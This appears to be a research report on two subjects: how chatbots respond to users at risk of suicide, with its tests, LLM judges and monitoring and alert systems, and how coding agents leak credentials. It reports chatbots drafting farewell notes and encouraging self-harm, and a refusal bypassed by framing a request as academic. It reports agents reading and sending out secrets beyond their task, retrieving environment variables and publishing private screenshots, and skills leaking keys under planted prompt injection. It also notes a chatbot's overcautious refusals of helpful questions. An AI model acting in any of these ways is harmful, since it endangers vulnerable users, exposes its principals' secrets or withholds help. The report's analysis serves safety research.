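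Recent models rarely encourage suicide explicitly, and they reinforce delusions much less than their predecessors did. But most are still too willing to help with tasks when the user's distress should have been apparent. They write fiction about suicide, draft farewell notes and help with practical preparations for death. Transluce's chief scientist, Sarah Schwettmann, told Axios that models aren't good at detecting the distress behind such requests. Schoene and Canca exploited the same weakness when they recast a dangerous question as academic work.

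Chatbots now often urge the user to seek support and then supply the harmful text they asked for in the same reply. This is progress, since older systems more often supplied it without expressing concern, but it makes tests harder to design. A scorer that looks for a hotline number will find one in many harmful replies. OpenAI said the report "shows encouraging progress" and that the company had more work underway, while Google said Gemini continues to improve. Anthropic said such reports help it see where its safeguards hold up.

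### Companion apps

SIM-VAIL reached its models through an API, while *MIRROR-Eval*, published in October 2026, tested deployed systems through their public interfaces. The accompanying paper, *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026), compares general chatbots with companion apps, which companies design for an ongoing relationship with the user.

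The companion apps were Replika and Character.AI, where users can create their own characters. The team tested three Character.AI characters, a best friend, a therapist and a "bully cheerleader". The general chatbots were Grok 4.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Six simulated people in multilingual Singapore, ranging from teenagers to an elderly widow, talked to each of these eight configurations at two stages of a crisis, thinking about suicide without a plan and planning it. The team ran ten 20-turn conversations for each combination of person, configuration and stage, for a total of 960.

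An LLM judge, GPT-5.4, marked each reply for nine harmful behaviours and seven protective ones. A protective behaviour didn't cancel a harmful one. These are the shares of conversations that contained at least five harmful marks:

| System | Conversations with five or more harmful marks |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, therapist | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, bully cheerleader | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, best friend | 85.0% |
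| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

Chatbots that recognised the danger did not always reply safely. Grok recognised the risk in 85% of conversations and still had one of the highest rates of harm. Liao and colleagues call the companion apps' harm "crisis-agnostic", because how safely an app behaved did not depend on whether it recognised the crisis. The apps listened without judgement fairly often, but their coverage of crisis referrals was only 5.4%, compared with 82.9% for the general chatbots.

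The difference between the two stages is more worrying than the overall rates. When the simulated person moved from thinking about suicide to planning it, GPT-5.5's average fell from 3.0 harmful marks per conversation to 1.3, while Replika's rose from 6.0 to 18.0 and the best-friend character's rose from 10.6 to 21.2. In 170 of the 240 planning conversations with companion apps, the app glorified suicide, encouraged steps towards it or gave dangerous information.

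The marks for one of the nine harmful behaviours, "substituting professional care", need careful interpretation. They increased more than any others at the planning stage, from 2.02 to 5.77 per conversation among companion apps. Only four of the six experts who reviewed the definitions agreed with this one. A character called a therapist may also receive these marks just for playing its part. This could inflate the totals, but the gap between the companion apps and the two safest chatbots is too large for it to be the full explanation.

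### How well LLM judges agree with clinicians

All the automated results depend on the judge. The most careful check of a judge comes from VERA-MH, a test of how chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide. As *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) explains, the judge rates the chatbot on five dimensions: whether it noticed signs of risk, asked about them, guided the user to human help, stayed supportive and respected the limits of what an AI should do. For each dimension, the judge answers a series of narrow questions, mostly yes or no, starting with the most serious failures. The first failure it finds sets the rating at either "high potential for harm" or "suboptimal". A chatbot is rated "best practice" only if the judge finds no failures in the series.

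Bentley, Belli and colleagues, in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), compared an earlier version of this judge with people. Six licensed clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations, three clinicians to each, without knowing which chatbot they were reading. The judge then rated the same conversations by the same rules. To measure agreement, the team used Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for the matches that would occur by luck:

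$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. The clinicians differed in 229 of 1,350 pairs of ratings, or about 17%. If they had assigned ratings at random in the same proportions, they would have differed in about 72% of pairs. Alpha is therefore about $1 - 0.17/0.72$, and the exact calculation gives the paper's 0.77. Agreement between the judge and the clinicians' majority view was 0.81 with GPT-4o as the judge, and ranged from 0.77 to 0.82 across the four judge models the team tried.

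The judge agreed with the clinicians about as well as they agreed with one another. That is a good result, but the clinicians did disagree, most commonly when one chose "best practice" and another chose "high potential for harm". This is partly because a different answer to a single question in the chain can move a rating from one extreme to the other.

The judge's misses matter more for safety than its average agreement with clinicians. A majority of clinicians found a high potential for harm in 106 ratings. The judge missed 16 to 24 of these (15% to 23%), depending on the model. It also agreed with clinicians better when the user's risk was imminent and openly disclosed than when it was lower or disclosed less openly, although the groups were small. Earlier tests found that chatbots did worst on subtle signs of risk, and the judges may have the same weakness.

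Most of the harm in these conversations was also fairly mild compared with the cases that reach the news. The largest group of "high potential for harm" ratings (144) went to chatbots that failed to ask whether the user was safe or having suicidal thoughts. Only ten ratings concerned information about methods. Good overall agreement is therefore weak evidence that a judge would reliably catch a reply containing such information, the failure most people would want a test to find.

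The other automated tests have weaker support. For SIM-VAIL, two judge models from different companies gave risk scores that correlated at 0.9. Correlation measures whether the judges rank conversations alike, so it would stay high even if one were consistently more lenient. The preprint checked the scores against the judgment of one psychiatrist, who was also a lead author, using conversations chosen because they were clearly good or clearly bad. The University of Oxford reports "substantial agreement with clinicians" in the published study. For *MIRROR-Eval*, the six experts voted on the definitions, but nobody compared the judge's marks on actual conversations with the experts' own.

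### How realistic simulated users are

Even a perfect judge would not help much if the simulated users behaved unlike people. In early versions of VERA-MH, the simulated users wrote several paragraphs of correct prose, put their states of mind between asterisks and thanked the chatbot profusely. The designers then instructed them to match their character's language and to leave if they were getting nothing useful. After that change, many ended the conversation in apparent frustration.

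The clinicians rated the realism of the simulated users in the 90 conversations on a scale from 1 to 5. The users averaged 3.43 for how they presented as people with mental health concerns and 2.89 for how they communicated. Repetition was the most noticeable flaw. The team has since given the users a memory of their earlier statements, which seems to help.

They also didn't always play the person they were meant to play. Clinicians saw the intended level of suicide risk in 72% of ratings, and when they disagreed, they nearly always rated the person as being at lower risk than the profile specified. The match was much worse for disclosure, meaning how openly the user talked about suicidal thoughts, at 37%. This weakens exactly the part of the test that should be hardest. If a user who ought to drop one vague hint ends up explaining everything, the chatbot gets credit for noticing something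 obvious. (In one of the 90 conversations, the model refused to play a suicidal person at all. Models that play users have had safety training too.)

Transluce tried to make its simulated users more realistic by using data from OpenAI and Anthropic. The two companies scanned chats from a set period and sent Transluce anonymised patterns of how people talk to their models, but not the conversations themselves. These patterns should help the simulated users match real users' vocabulary and the kinds of request they make. They can't establish that a simulated user reacts to a bad reply as a real person would, and in a long conversation every later message depends on that reaction. None of these tests measured what happened to people after they read the replies.

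In SIM-VAIL, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the user and was also one of the nine models tested, of which it came out safest. This overlap could have skewed its result, since a model might find its own weak points either less or more easily than those of other models. The preprint does not establish which. Repeating the audit with a different model as the user would be an obvious way to check.

### Who pays for the tests

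The organisations behind these tests have different interests in the results. The Center for Countering Digital Hate runs public campaigns and advocates for policy, and alarming results help its campaigns. The Associated Press's review provides outside support for the center's account of the live conversations but not for its 53% figure.

Spring Health, a mental health company, paid for the VERA-MH validation. It employed the six clinicians and employs all of the authors, who also own equity in it. Bentley and colleagues acknowledge that shared training and workplace habits may have inflated the agreement among the clinicians. The test is meant for specialised mental health chatbots as well as general ones, so Spring Health is helping to write the standard for its own industry. But it has published the code, the conversations and the clinicians' ratings, so others can redo the analysis.

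Researchers at Microsoft AI and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, co-wrote SIM-VAIL, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns*. Microsoft sells its own chatbot, Copilot, which was not among the nine models tested. Transluce is a nonprofit, but it needed help from developers whose models it studies, and it plans to make its evaluation tools public later in 2026. *MIRROR-Eval*, from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, and the research organisation FAR.AI, needed no company's cooperation.

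These interests don't show that any result is wrong, but they make agreement between organisations with different interests more valuable. SIM-VAIL and Transluce, for example, both found that newer models were generally safer.

### Why the results do not form one ranking

It is tempting to collect the figures into a league table of chatbots. The tests differ too much for that:

| Test | Source of the user's messages | What answered | What the scores describe |
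|---|---|---|---|
| McBain and colleagues | 30 fixed questions | Chatbots, one question at a time | Answers at each level of risk |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate, large-scale exercise | 60 fixed prompts | OpenAI's API | Share of replies judged harmful |
| Weilnhammer and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 30 profiles, up to 10 turns | Nine models | Severity from 1 to 10, for each turn and conversation |
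| Axios on Transluce | Simulated users informed by patterns from real chats | 77 model versions | 14 behaviours |
| Belli and colleagues | A model with 100 profiles, up to 30 turns | Models through an API, ignoring pop-ups and referral to staff | Share of conversations at each rating, on five dimensions |
| Liao and colleagues | Google's Gemma 3 with six profiles, 20 turns | Public products | Harmful marks per conversation |

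A chatbot can look more harmful when a test counts conversations instead of replies. Claude Sonnet 5 received at least one harmful mark in 46.7% of its *MIRROR-Eval* conversations, which looks nearly as bad as the 53% that the Center for Countering Digital Hate reported for OpenAI's model. But each conversation contained 20 replies, and Claude averaged 1.4 marks per conversation, so at most 7% of its replies can have had a mark. Longer conversations give a chatbot more chances to fail at least once, so even a fairly safe one will look bad by this measure.

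The ranking of chatbots can also change between tests. Schoene and Canca's 2026 test found Grok level with Claude's Sonnet model, but SIM-VAIL and *MIRROR-Eval* found a large gap between the two. The tests differed in model versions, users and definitions of failure, so the published results don't show which difference was responsible. Claims of progress have the same weakness when the old and new figures come from different studies. Jordan News compares Transluce's results with earlier findings that older models reinforced delusions in up to 82% of simulated conversations, but a drop from that figure would reflect changes in the test as well as any improvement in the models.

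The tests could score the same reply differently. Suppose a chatbot expresses concern, gives the right crisis number and then writes the farewell note that the user asked for. A scorer that only checks for a crisis number would pass it. *MIRROR-Eval* would count the whole conversation as harmful if its judge flagged the note. VERA-MH could give the reply its best rating for guiding the user to human care and its worst for respecting the limits of AI.

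## Monitoring real conversations for suicide risk

A company that runs a chatbot can look for suicide risk in conversations as they happen. Unlike testing, this gives the company a chance to help the person typing. If software detects danger, the company can change the chatbot's next reply, show a helpline, ask a reviewer to read the conversation or alert someone who knows the user. The last two may help more, but they take more staff time and intrude more on privacy, so false alarms at those steps do more harm.

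### From a message to an alert

Monitoring usually starts with a classifier and its threshold. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists other tools used alongside classifiers, including blocklists, software that recognises copies of known files, and reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

The first response can be automatic, so that nobody at the company has to read the conversation. In September 2025, Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported that OpenAI had begun to send some conversations with signs of acute distress to GPT-5-thinking, a reasoning model, because OpenAI said it applies safety guidelines more consistently.

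Trained reviewers assess flagged conversations in context, including the surrounding messages and the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss a flag, ban the account or send the case for closer investigation. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk to other people. In August 2025, OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, because conversations with ChatGPT are uniquely private. Its April 2026 account still mentions the police only in connection with harm to others.

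OpenAI's position on minors is less clear. *ChatGPT will now contact police if it detects “imminent harm” from user*, a reposted news article, quotes the company as saying it would try to contact the parents of a minor in distress and, if it could not reach them, would contact the authorities in case of imminent harm. But according to ConsumerAffairs' *OpenAI adds new safeguards to ChatGPT amid rising mental-health concerns*, OpenAI had not released a final policy when its chief executive, Sam Altman, said calling the authorities "may be very reasonable" in such cases.

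The alerts to parents are better documented. Since September 2025, parents have been able to link their account to their teenager's, and OpenAI may notify them if its software and reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress. Parents can't read the conversations. (Meta announced a related alert for Instagram in February 2026, which tells parents if a teenager repeatedly searches for terms about suicide, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI to alert 'Trusted Contact' if it detects potential self-harm risk*.)

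Adults have had an optional equivalent since May 2026, described in OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). The user names one adult in the settings, and that person has a week to accept the invitation. If monitoring later detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT warns the user that OpenAI may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small team then reviews the case, aiming to finish within an hour, and decides whether to send an alert.

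Engadget's *ChatGPT can reach out to a friend if you're at risk* reports that the alert tells the contact the user "may be going through a difficult time" and encourages the contact to check in. The alert identifies self-harm as the concern but includes no part of the conversation.

The process for Ash, the commercial mental health chatbot, has fewer steps. *Beyond Simulations* describes a classifier that runs alongside the chatbot without seeing its replies. The first stage converts each message into numbers that represent its meaning and flags anything that might indicate risk. A slower language model then checks the flagged messages for false alarms. If it confirms a risk, the app shows a banner with crisis resources and ways to reach human support. The company's software also monitors Ash's replies more closely for up to five turns. Ash can also give out a crisis line when the classifier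 hasn't flagged anything. The paper describes no step in which the company contacts a relative or the police.

### Why most flags can be false alarms

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) still used OpenAI's October 2025 data in September 2026. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026. If the rate had not changed, about 1.35 million users would have shown these signs each week.

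That is a great many people but a tiny share of users, which makes them hard to pick out. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of the users who show the signs and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. These rates are illustrative and do not describe OpenAI's system. In a million users, they would produce these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users who show the signs | 1,350 | 150 | 1,500 |
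| Users who do not | 9,985 | 988,515 | 998,500 |
| All users | 11,335 | 988,665 | 1,000,000 |

The classifier flags about 11,300 people, of whom only 1,350, or 12%, show the signs it is looking for. If $p$ is the share of users who show the signs, $s$ the share of them that the classifier catches, and $f$ the share of other users it wrongly flags, then:

$$\text{share of flags that are correct} = \frac{ps}{ps + (1-p)f}$$

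The result is low because $p$ is small. Even if a classifier caught everyone who showed the signs, only 13% of its flags would be correct if it wrongly flagged 1% of the rest. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would help much more, raising the share of correct flags to 57%.

Even the 1% rate is harder to achieve than it looks, because the classifier checks every message. For someone who sends 100 messages a week, keeping the weekly chance of a false alarm at 1% means the classifier can wrongly flag only about one in 10,000 messages.

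For a service with 900 million weekly users, the illustrative rates would produce about 10 million flagged people a week. If each took five minutes to review, OpenAI would need more than 21,000 full-time reviewers, but it says a small team reviews Trusted Contact cases. Reviewers can therefore see only a small part of what a sensitive classifier flags. A company could set a low threshold for showing a helpline, where a mistake does little harm, and a much higher one for human review. But with the higher threshold, some people who are in danger would not reach a reviewer.

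A second automatic check, like the one in Ash, can shorten the reviewers' queue. Suppose it keeps 90% of the correct flags and 5% of the false ones. Reviewers would then see about 1,700 people per million users, and 71% of these flags would be correct. But the two checks together would miss 285 of the 1,500 people who showed signs of risk, up from 150 with the first check alone.

OpenAI acknowledges the problem in a footnote to its estimate, comparing it to testing for a rare disease, where even a highly accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. This also affects the 0.15% figure, because OpenAI needed a detection system to produce it. False alarms would make the estimate too high, and missed cases would make it too low. The figure also leaves out people who only hint at a plan. A correct flag means only that the conversation contains the signs, not that the person will attempt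 suicide.

### Chat logs from 19 people who reported harm

Counting people at risk does not show how the chatbot replied to them. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined chatbot replies in the logs of 19 users who had suffered psychological harm, according to the users themselves or their relatives. Some were found through a support group, and some had already shared their logs with journalists. The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, most of them with GPT-4o.

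The team had a Gemini model label the messages. It read each message with the three before it and scored how well the message matched a written description. For messages about harm, the team accepted only scores of at least nine out of ten. Gemini flagged 81 messages as expressing suicidal or self-harm thoughts. Two researchers read all 81 and confirmed 69.

A strict threshold therefore kept false alarms to 12 in a very large set of messages. But the two researchers checked only what Gemini flagged, so the 69 don't include any disclosures it missed. Moore and colleagues note that people use many euphemisms for suicide. The researchers also had to revise their instructions repeatedly to help the model tell role-play from sincere statements.

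In response to the 69 messages, the chatbot acknowledged the user's painful feelings in 66.2% of cases and discouraged self-harm or referred the user to outside help in 56.4%. It encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%, or about seven cases. One of the 19 users died by suicide while exchanging messages with the chatbot.

These percentages don't measure how often chatbots fail in general, because the researchers recruited people whose conversations had gone badly, and all the logs they kept contained signs of delusional thinking. But the study shows that the failures seen in simulated conversations also happened in real ones, including after people had disclosed suicidal thoughts. The low rate of discouragement and referral is worrying because these 69 messages expressed the risk clearly enough for a strict classifier to find them.

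### Twenty thousand conversations with Ash

The conversations in *Beyond Simulations* give a better picture of ordinary use, although only of one product, Ash. The team randomly selected 10,000 conversations from September 2025 and 10,000 from December, all from users who had agreed to share their data for research. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash and helped to fund a fifth author's research. The transcripts remain private to protect users, so outsiders can't repeat the review.

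An LLM judge read each conversation four times, and psychologists reviewed those that the judge had flagged but Ash's own safety classifier had not. In September, a single flag was enough to send a conversation for review. The psychologists received 276 conversations, of which 231 contained no suicidal thoughts or self-injury. Because of the base-rate problem, just 10,000 conversations had produced more false alarms than the psychologists could keep reviewing, so in December the team required three flags out of four. The psychologists then received 68 conversations, of which 33 were false alarms.

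Across both months, the psychologists confirmed 80 cases of suicidal thoughts or self-injury that the safety classifier had missed. Ash had provided crisis resources in 77. The other three concerned self-injury. In one, the user mentioned it ambiguously at the end of the conversation. In another, Ash got the user to commit to contacting someone but gave no hotline. In the third, Ash calmed the user without offering resources, and the user later wrote that the urge had passed. *Beyond Simulations* counts all three as failures, although the last conversation may have gone well.

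The paper reports a failure rate of 0.38%, or three of the 800 conversations that the judge flagged. Counting all 800 makes the system look better, because many of them were false alarms. The failure rate is 3.75% among the 80 confirmed cases that the classifier missed.

The team also had clinicians read 600 random conversations without showing them what the software had flagged. They found six with suicidal thoughts or self-injury, and Ash had offered crisis resources in all six. When a sample of $n$ conversations contains no failures, the upper 95% limit on the failure rate is roughly $3/n$, so the paper concludes that failures probably occur in at most $3/600$, or 0.5%, of all conversations. But only 1% of the sample involved any risk, so a failure rate of 0.5% would mean that Ash missed half of the people who needed help. The six successes are encouraging but too few to rule this out.

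The judge flagged all six of these conversations and wrongly flagged five others, a false-alarm rate of 0.84%, which is close to the illustrative 1%. In Ash's conversations, 6 of its 11 flags were correct. In a population where only 0.15% of people showed signs of risk, about 15% of its flags would be correct, assuming it caught all of those people and had the same false-alarm rate.

*Beyond Simulations* also ran Ash through four published tests without its safety classifier or banner. Two were too easy to distinguish between current systems, because Ash and the general-purpose models passed nearly every time, even on a test based on Schoene and Canca's 2025 scripts. Ash gave harmful replies to 0.4% of the Center for Countering Digital Hate's prompts about self-harm and suicide, and to 10% when the user claimed the request was for work.

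These rates can't predict the three failures in 20,000 conversations, because every test prompt was risky and few real conversations were. Another difference is that the tests looked for harmful content, while the audit checked whether the user received crisis resources. The audit would therefore pass the replies Transluce found that mixed support with harmful help.

Real conversations can also contain risks that a test designer would probably not invent. One Ash user explained a private code in which symbols and colours stood for self-harm and degrees of danger. When the user later wrote only in the code, the safety classifier missed the risk, but Ash recognised the meaning and offered crisis resources.

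The fourth test suggests that Ash's caution can keep users from getting helpful answers. On McBain and colleagues' 30 questions about suicide, Ash answered directly 11% of the time, compared with 54% to 68% for three GPT-5 models. Asked about the best online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts, it answered directly in only 25 of 100 attempts. *Beyond Simulations* acknowledges that this could reflect indiscriminate avoidance rather than a careful response to risk. An audit that counts only missing crisis resources would not detect this problem.

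### What the lawsuits dispute

Detecting suicide risk does little good unless a useful response follows. According to ConsumerAffairs, the Raine family claims that ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicide and that OpenAI "intentionally" weakened its self-harm safeguards before he died. Engadget describes a teenager's wrongful-death case from the same year, evidently this one. The complaint alleges that he told ChatGPT about four earlier suicide attempts and that it then helped him plan his death.

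If the allegation about the four attempts is correct, he disclosed his risk explicitly, and the main question is how the system responded. In August 2025, after his death, OpenAI described its responses to self-harm as supportive language, helplines and blocked replies, and described human review only for threats to other people. Under those procedures, even a perfect classifier would not have led anyone to contact his family. OpenAI introduced alerts to parents the following month and Trusted Contact in May 2026.

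OpenAI responded to the family by saying it had trained ChatGPT to direct people to professional help. In its February 2026 update on the mental health cases as a group, the company asks people to reserve judgment until the facts emerge in court and argues that the first filings often leave out important circumstances. It promises to handle the cases with care and to keep improving ChatGPT whatever their outcome.

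Besides the Raine family's lawsuit, two legal organisations filed seven others against OpenAI in November 2025, with allegations that included dependency, delusions and suicide, as Moore and colleagues note. By late February 2026, a court had brought several of the ChatGPT cases together in one proceeding in California, and the plaintiffs' lawyers had said they intended to file more. Coordinating the cases lets one judge manage them but does not decide whether any of the claims are true.

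### Intervention, privacy and the fear of being reported

The case for alerting someone is that contact with other people protects against suicide, and some users may have told only a chatbot how they feel. The psychologist Ursula Whiteside, who runs a suicide prevention nonprofit, told NPR that she and her colleagues had held focus groups with people who had had suicidal thoughts. The participants liked the idea of choosing a contact in advance, while they were thinking clearly.

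Another psychologist, Jennifer Lockman, pointed out that people seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden to others. A chatbot's suggestion may not overcome that belief, and a trained clinician can help someone work out whom to choose. She supports offering another route to human contact but wants to see research on its effects before she believes it saves lives.

False alarms are a strong argument against sending alerts automatically. At the illustrative rates, nearly nine in ten alerts to relatives would be about a crisis that the conversation did not contain. Human review can prevent many of these mistakes, but it requires strangers to read messages that the user may have thought were private. Warnings stored for later may also be wrong. The notes that ChatGPT can carry from one conversation to another averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy in OpenAI's own evaluation,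 so some presumably contain errors about a very sensitive subject.

A user who fears a call to the police or a parent may also stop mentioning suicide, or switch to a chatbot with no monitoring. Both the chatbot and the classifier would then have less evidence that the user is in danger. None of the studies of real logs measured how often this happens. The risk is probably greatest for teenagers who are in conflict with the parent who would receive the alert.

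Trusted Contact meets many of these objections. The user chooses the recipient, gets a warning before any alert goes out and can remove the contact at any time. But it can't help people who have never set it up. NPR's reporter, her editor and several other users had never seen a prompt about it. A colleague who created a new account didn't see one either. When she asked ChatGPT about the feature by voice, it first suggested she was thinking of another app. OpenAI told NPR the feature did not yet work in voice conversations. The company reported "good adoption" but gave no numbers.

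Low enrolment would cancel out most of the benefit of an accurate classifier. If one in twenty people at risk had named a contact, a system that detected 90% of those at risk could alert someone for only about 68 of the 1,500 at-risk people in each million users. Holly Wilcox, who directs the Center for Suicide Prevention at the Johns Hopkins Bloomberg School of Public Health, told NPR that it would be ideal to offer the feature to everyone before an emergency. This seems a better first step than sending more cases to the police, because it could reach more people without taking away their choice.

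According to ConsumerAffairs, California lawmakers passed a law in 2025 that requires chatbots that interact with minors to remind users that they are not human and to direct those with suicidal thoughts to emergency services. ConsumerAffairs also mentions notifying parents or authorities "in some cases", but doesn't specify which cases. Requiring notification would go much further than requiring chatbots to direct users to help, and one line in a news report is weak evidence that the law does so.

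## How agents leak credentials during ordinary work

Agents can leak credentials with no attacker involved. They need keys and passwords for much of their work, and what they read tends to end up in other files, some of which people later publish. The problem is older than agents. Meli, McNiece and Reaves (2019) found in *How Bad Can It Git?* that developers frequently leaked secrets by accident on GitHub, a site for sharing code, because they commonly wrote the secrets into their programs. Agents have added new places where a key can end up.

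### From a configuration file to a public repository

A developer might keep a database password in a file called `.env`, a common place for settings that a program needs when it starts. Any program running under the developer's account can read that file. Some configuration files can also be read by other users of the computer. In 2025, the security firm Trail of Bits found that Claude Desktop, Anthropic's app for personal computers, stored its configuration on a Mac, including any keys, in a file that every user and program on the machine could read.

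When an agent opens the file, perhaps to find out why the program can't reach its database, the password enters the context window and reaches the model's provider. Telling the agent not to read the file may not prevent this. eve.gd's *Claude Code can consume transmit and compromise your env files* (2026) describes a case in which Claude read a developer's `.env` file despite his written instructions not to.

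Next, the harness may save a transcript of the session, or the agent may write notes for later sessions. Anyone who can open these files can read the password. The security firm Apiiro found credentials in chat transcripts, agents' memory files and deployment notes that developers had put on GitHub, according to Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub*.

When a user approves a command for future use, the agent's harness may save the whole command, including any password in it. *37 Credentials in a JSON File I Thought Was Just Config* (jimchristian-net.pages.dev, 2026) describes a settings file where credentials built up this way. The file synced between the owner's machines, so anyone with access to one of them could read it.

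An agent can also write a credential into code. Knostic, which sells protection against such leaks, reports that Claude Code put a Google Gemini key belonging to Knostic's chief executive into a test file and uploaded the file to a branch (a parallel version) of a project. Everyone with access to the project could then read the key.

An upload like this starts with a commit, a snapshot of the project's files. The version-control program Git adds each commit to the project's history, and the files and their history make up a repository. Anyone who copies the repository normally gets the older commits too, so they can still find the password after someone deletes it from the current files.

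If the repository is public, anyone can read the password, and someone may find it quickly. Idan Ben Ari of Cybenari left fake Amazon Web Services (AWS) keys in several public places, and someone used the ones on GitHub after about two minutes, according to the newsletter tl;dr sec.

A key can leak without most of these steps when developers write it directly into a file that configures an agent and then commit that file. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports 24,008 different secrets in configuration files on public GitHub for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to outside tools. GitGuardian, which sells software for detecting leaked secrets, confirmed that 2,117 of them worked. The company partly blames the setup guides for popular tools, which show users how to put a key in the file.

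Developers also put keys in the instruction files they write for agents. *The New .env*, from Radware, another security vendor, found that in two-thirds of the repositories that leaked a credential this way, the key appeared nowhere else in the project's documentation.

### Agents that go further than the task requires

An agent with a good reason to read one credential may read many others with it. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* describes a case found by the security company NordLayer. An engineer asked a coding agent to review proposed software changes, and the project's instructions directed it to an access token in a configuration file. The file also held production passwords, a token for the human resources system and credentials for a business intelligence service. The agent read the whole file in 10 sessions over three weeks, sending the contents to an outside AI service each time.

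The agent then found a fresh copy of the project that lacked the file. It retrieved all of the computer's environment variables (named values that the system passes to programs when it starts them), which exposed more passwords. Afterwards, it acknowledged the leak and recommended replacing the credentials.

The task required only the access token, so exposing the rest of the file was a leak under the definition used here. If the developers had kept the token in a separate file, the agent could have done the same work without exposing anything else. The agent's admission was accurate but came too late to protect anything, and it would not ordinarily carry over to a new session.

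In the cases that the firm Glow Security calls PixelLeak, agents put private screenshots in public repositories so that reviewers could see them. Developers had asked the agents to prove that a visual change worked, and reviewers needed screenshots from before and after. GitHub lets people attach images through a web browser, but the agents used a text-only command line that couldn't do this. Storing the screenshots in the private repository didn't work either, because GitHub's image service fetches pictures without logging in.

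TechRadar's *AI models are sharing sensitive data from tech companies* reports that Glow found more than 13,000 screenshots from 343 organisations. The agents didn't always invent the workaround themselves. Developers at about a third of the organisations used gitshot, a small open-source tool that publishes screenshots for code reviews.

At a manufacturer with more than 100,000 employees, an agent posted images of an internal billing screen, including a utility company's records, to a public repository under a developer's personal account. The manufacturer's security team missed the images because the repository was outside the company's GitHub organisation, and they were still online when Glow reported them.

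Business records are not credentials, but a key visible on the screen would have leaked in the same way. Most of the other leaks still required a person to decide to make something public, but PixelLeak did not. An access limit could restore that safeguard, since an agent whose account can't create public repositories would have to ask someone.

### A study of 17,022 agent skills

The security firms' cases show how leaks happen but not how common they are. Chen and colleagues measured this for agent skills on SkillsMP, a large open-source marketplace. They drew a random 10% sample of the 170,226 skills on the site in February 2026.

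| Stage | Skills remaining |
|---|---|
| Random sample | 17,022 |
| Credential-related terms in the description or code | 8,679 |
| Signs of unsafe handling in the description or code | 3,156 |
| Signs of a leak when run in a sandbox | 1,427 |
| Leak confirmed by reviewers | 520 |

The first two filtering steps used static analysis, which examines a program without running it. The team searched the descriptions for credential terms near words such as "send" or "log", and for wording typical of prompt injection or persuasion. They checked the code for credentials passed to functions that print, write to a file or send data over the network.

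They then ran each of the 3,156 candidates with Claude Code in a sandbox that recorded the skill's output, file activity and network traffic. The sandbox held fake credentials with a unique marker for each skill, so the team could trace any leak to its source. Each skill ran three times on an ordinary task and three times with hostile instructions planted in material it read. A skill advanced if it showed signs of a leak in at least two ordinary runs or one hostile run.

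Skills are often meant to send a key to a service, so three of the researchers compared each skill's behaviour with its stated purpose. They cleared 907 skills, classified 437 as vulnerable, meaning the developer had been careless, and classified 83 as malicious. These 520 vulnerable or malicious skills were 3.1% of the sample, which would mean about 5,200 affected skills in the whole marketplace. The true number could be higher, because the code analysis covered only Python and JavaScript and could not trace a credential after a program copied it into another variable.

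However, the paper probably overstates how many skills leak without an attacker. It reports that 466 of the 520 (89.6%) leaked during normal execution, but in its own sandbox tests, 237 of the vulnerable skills leaked in at most one ordinary run and were counted only because of the planted instructions. The other 200 vulnerable skills, or 1.2% of the sample, leaked reliably during ordinary work through carelessness alone.

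### Why debug output causes most of the issues

Chen and colleagues found 1,371 separate issues in the 437 vulnerable skills. A skill can appear in more than one row:

| How the credential leaks | Issues | Skills |
|---|---|---|
| Printed output, such as debug messages | 1,007 (73.5%) | 352 |
| Written into code, documentation or configuration | 249 (18.2%) | 107 |
| Passed insecurely, for example as part of a command | 110 (8.0%) | 77 |
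| Left in temporary files, caches or command history | 5 (0.4%) | 5 |

Programmers often print a value to check that their code works and forget to remove the line before publishing. If a programmer runs the code by hand, the value may go no further than their own screen, but when an agent runs it, the output enters the agent's context window and any printed credential is sent to the model's provider. Anyone who can question the agent in that session may also be able to retrieve the credential.

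One skill for Google Workspace, Google's office software, printed both an access token and a refresh token. Anyone who obtained the refresh token could use it to get new access tokens after the first one expired.

The 73.5% figure counts flaws and doesn't measure how much harm they cause. A key written into a skill's code can reach far more people than one in printed output, so the less common flaw can do more harm. But printing is probably easier to fix centrally, because a harness could remove recognisable credentials from the output before the model receives it, as Chen and colleagues recommend.

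### Reading the description and the code together

According to Chen and colleagues, 397 of the 520 cases (76.3%) came from the interaction between a skill's written instructions and its code. For example, the instructions might tell the agent to pass the user's password to a function that forwards it to a server not named in the instructions. Because the instructions look like an ordinary login and the code looks like an ordinary network request, a reader has to compare the two to see that the password is being leaked.

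Another 107 cases involved code alone and 16 written instructions alone. Part of the 76.3% follows from the definition of leakage, since judging whether a skill's purpose requires a transfer depends on knowing that purpose.

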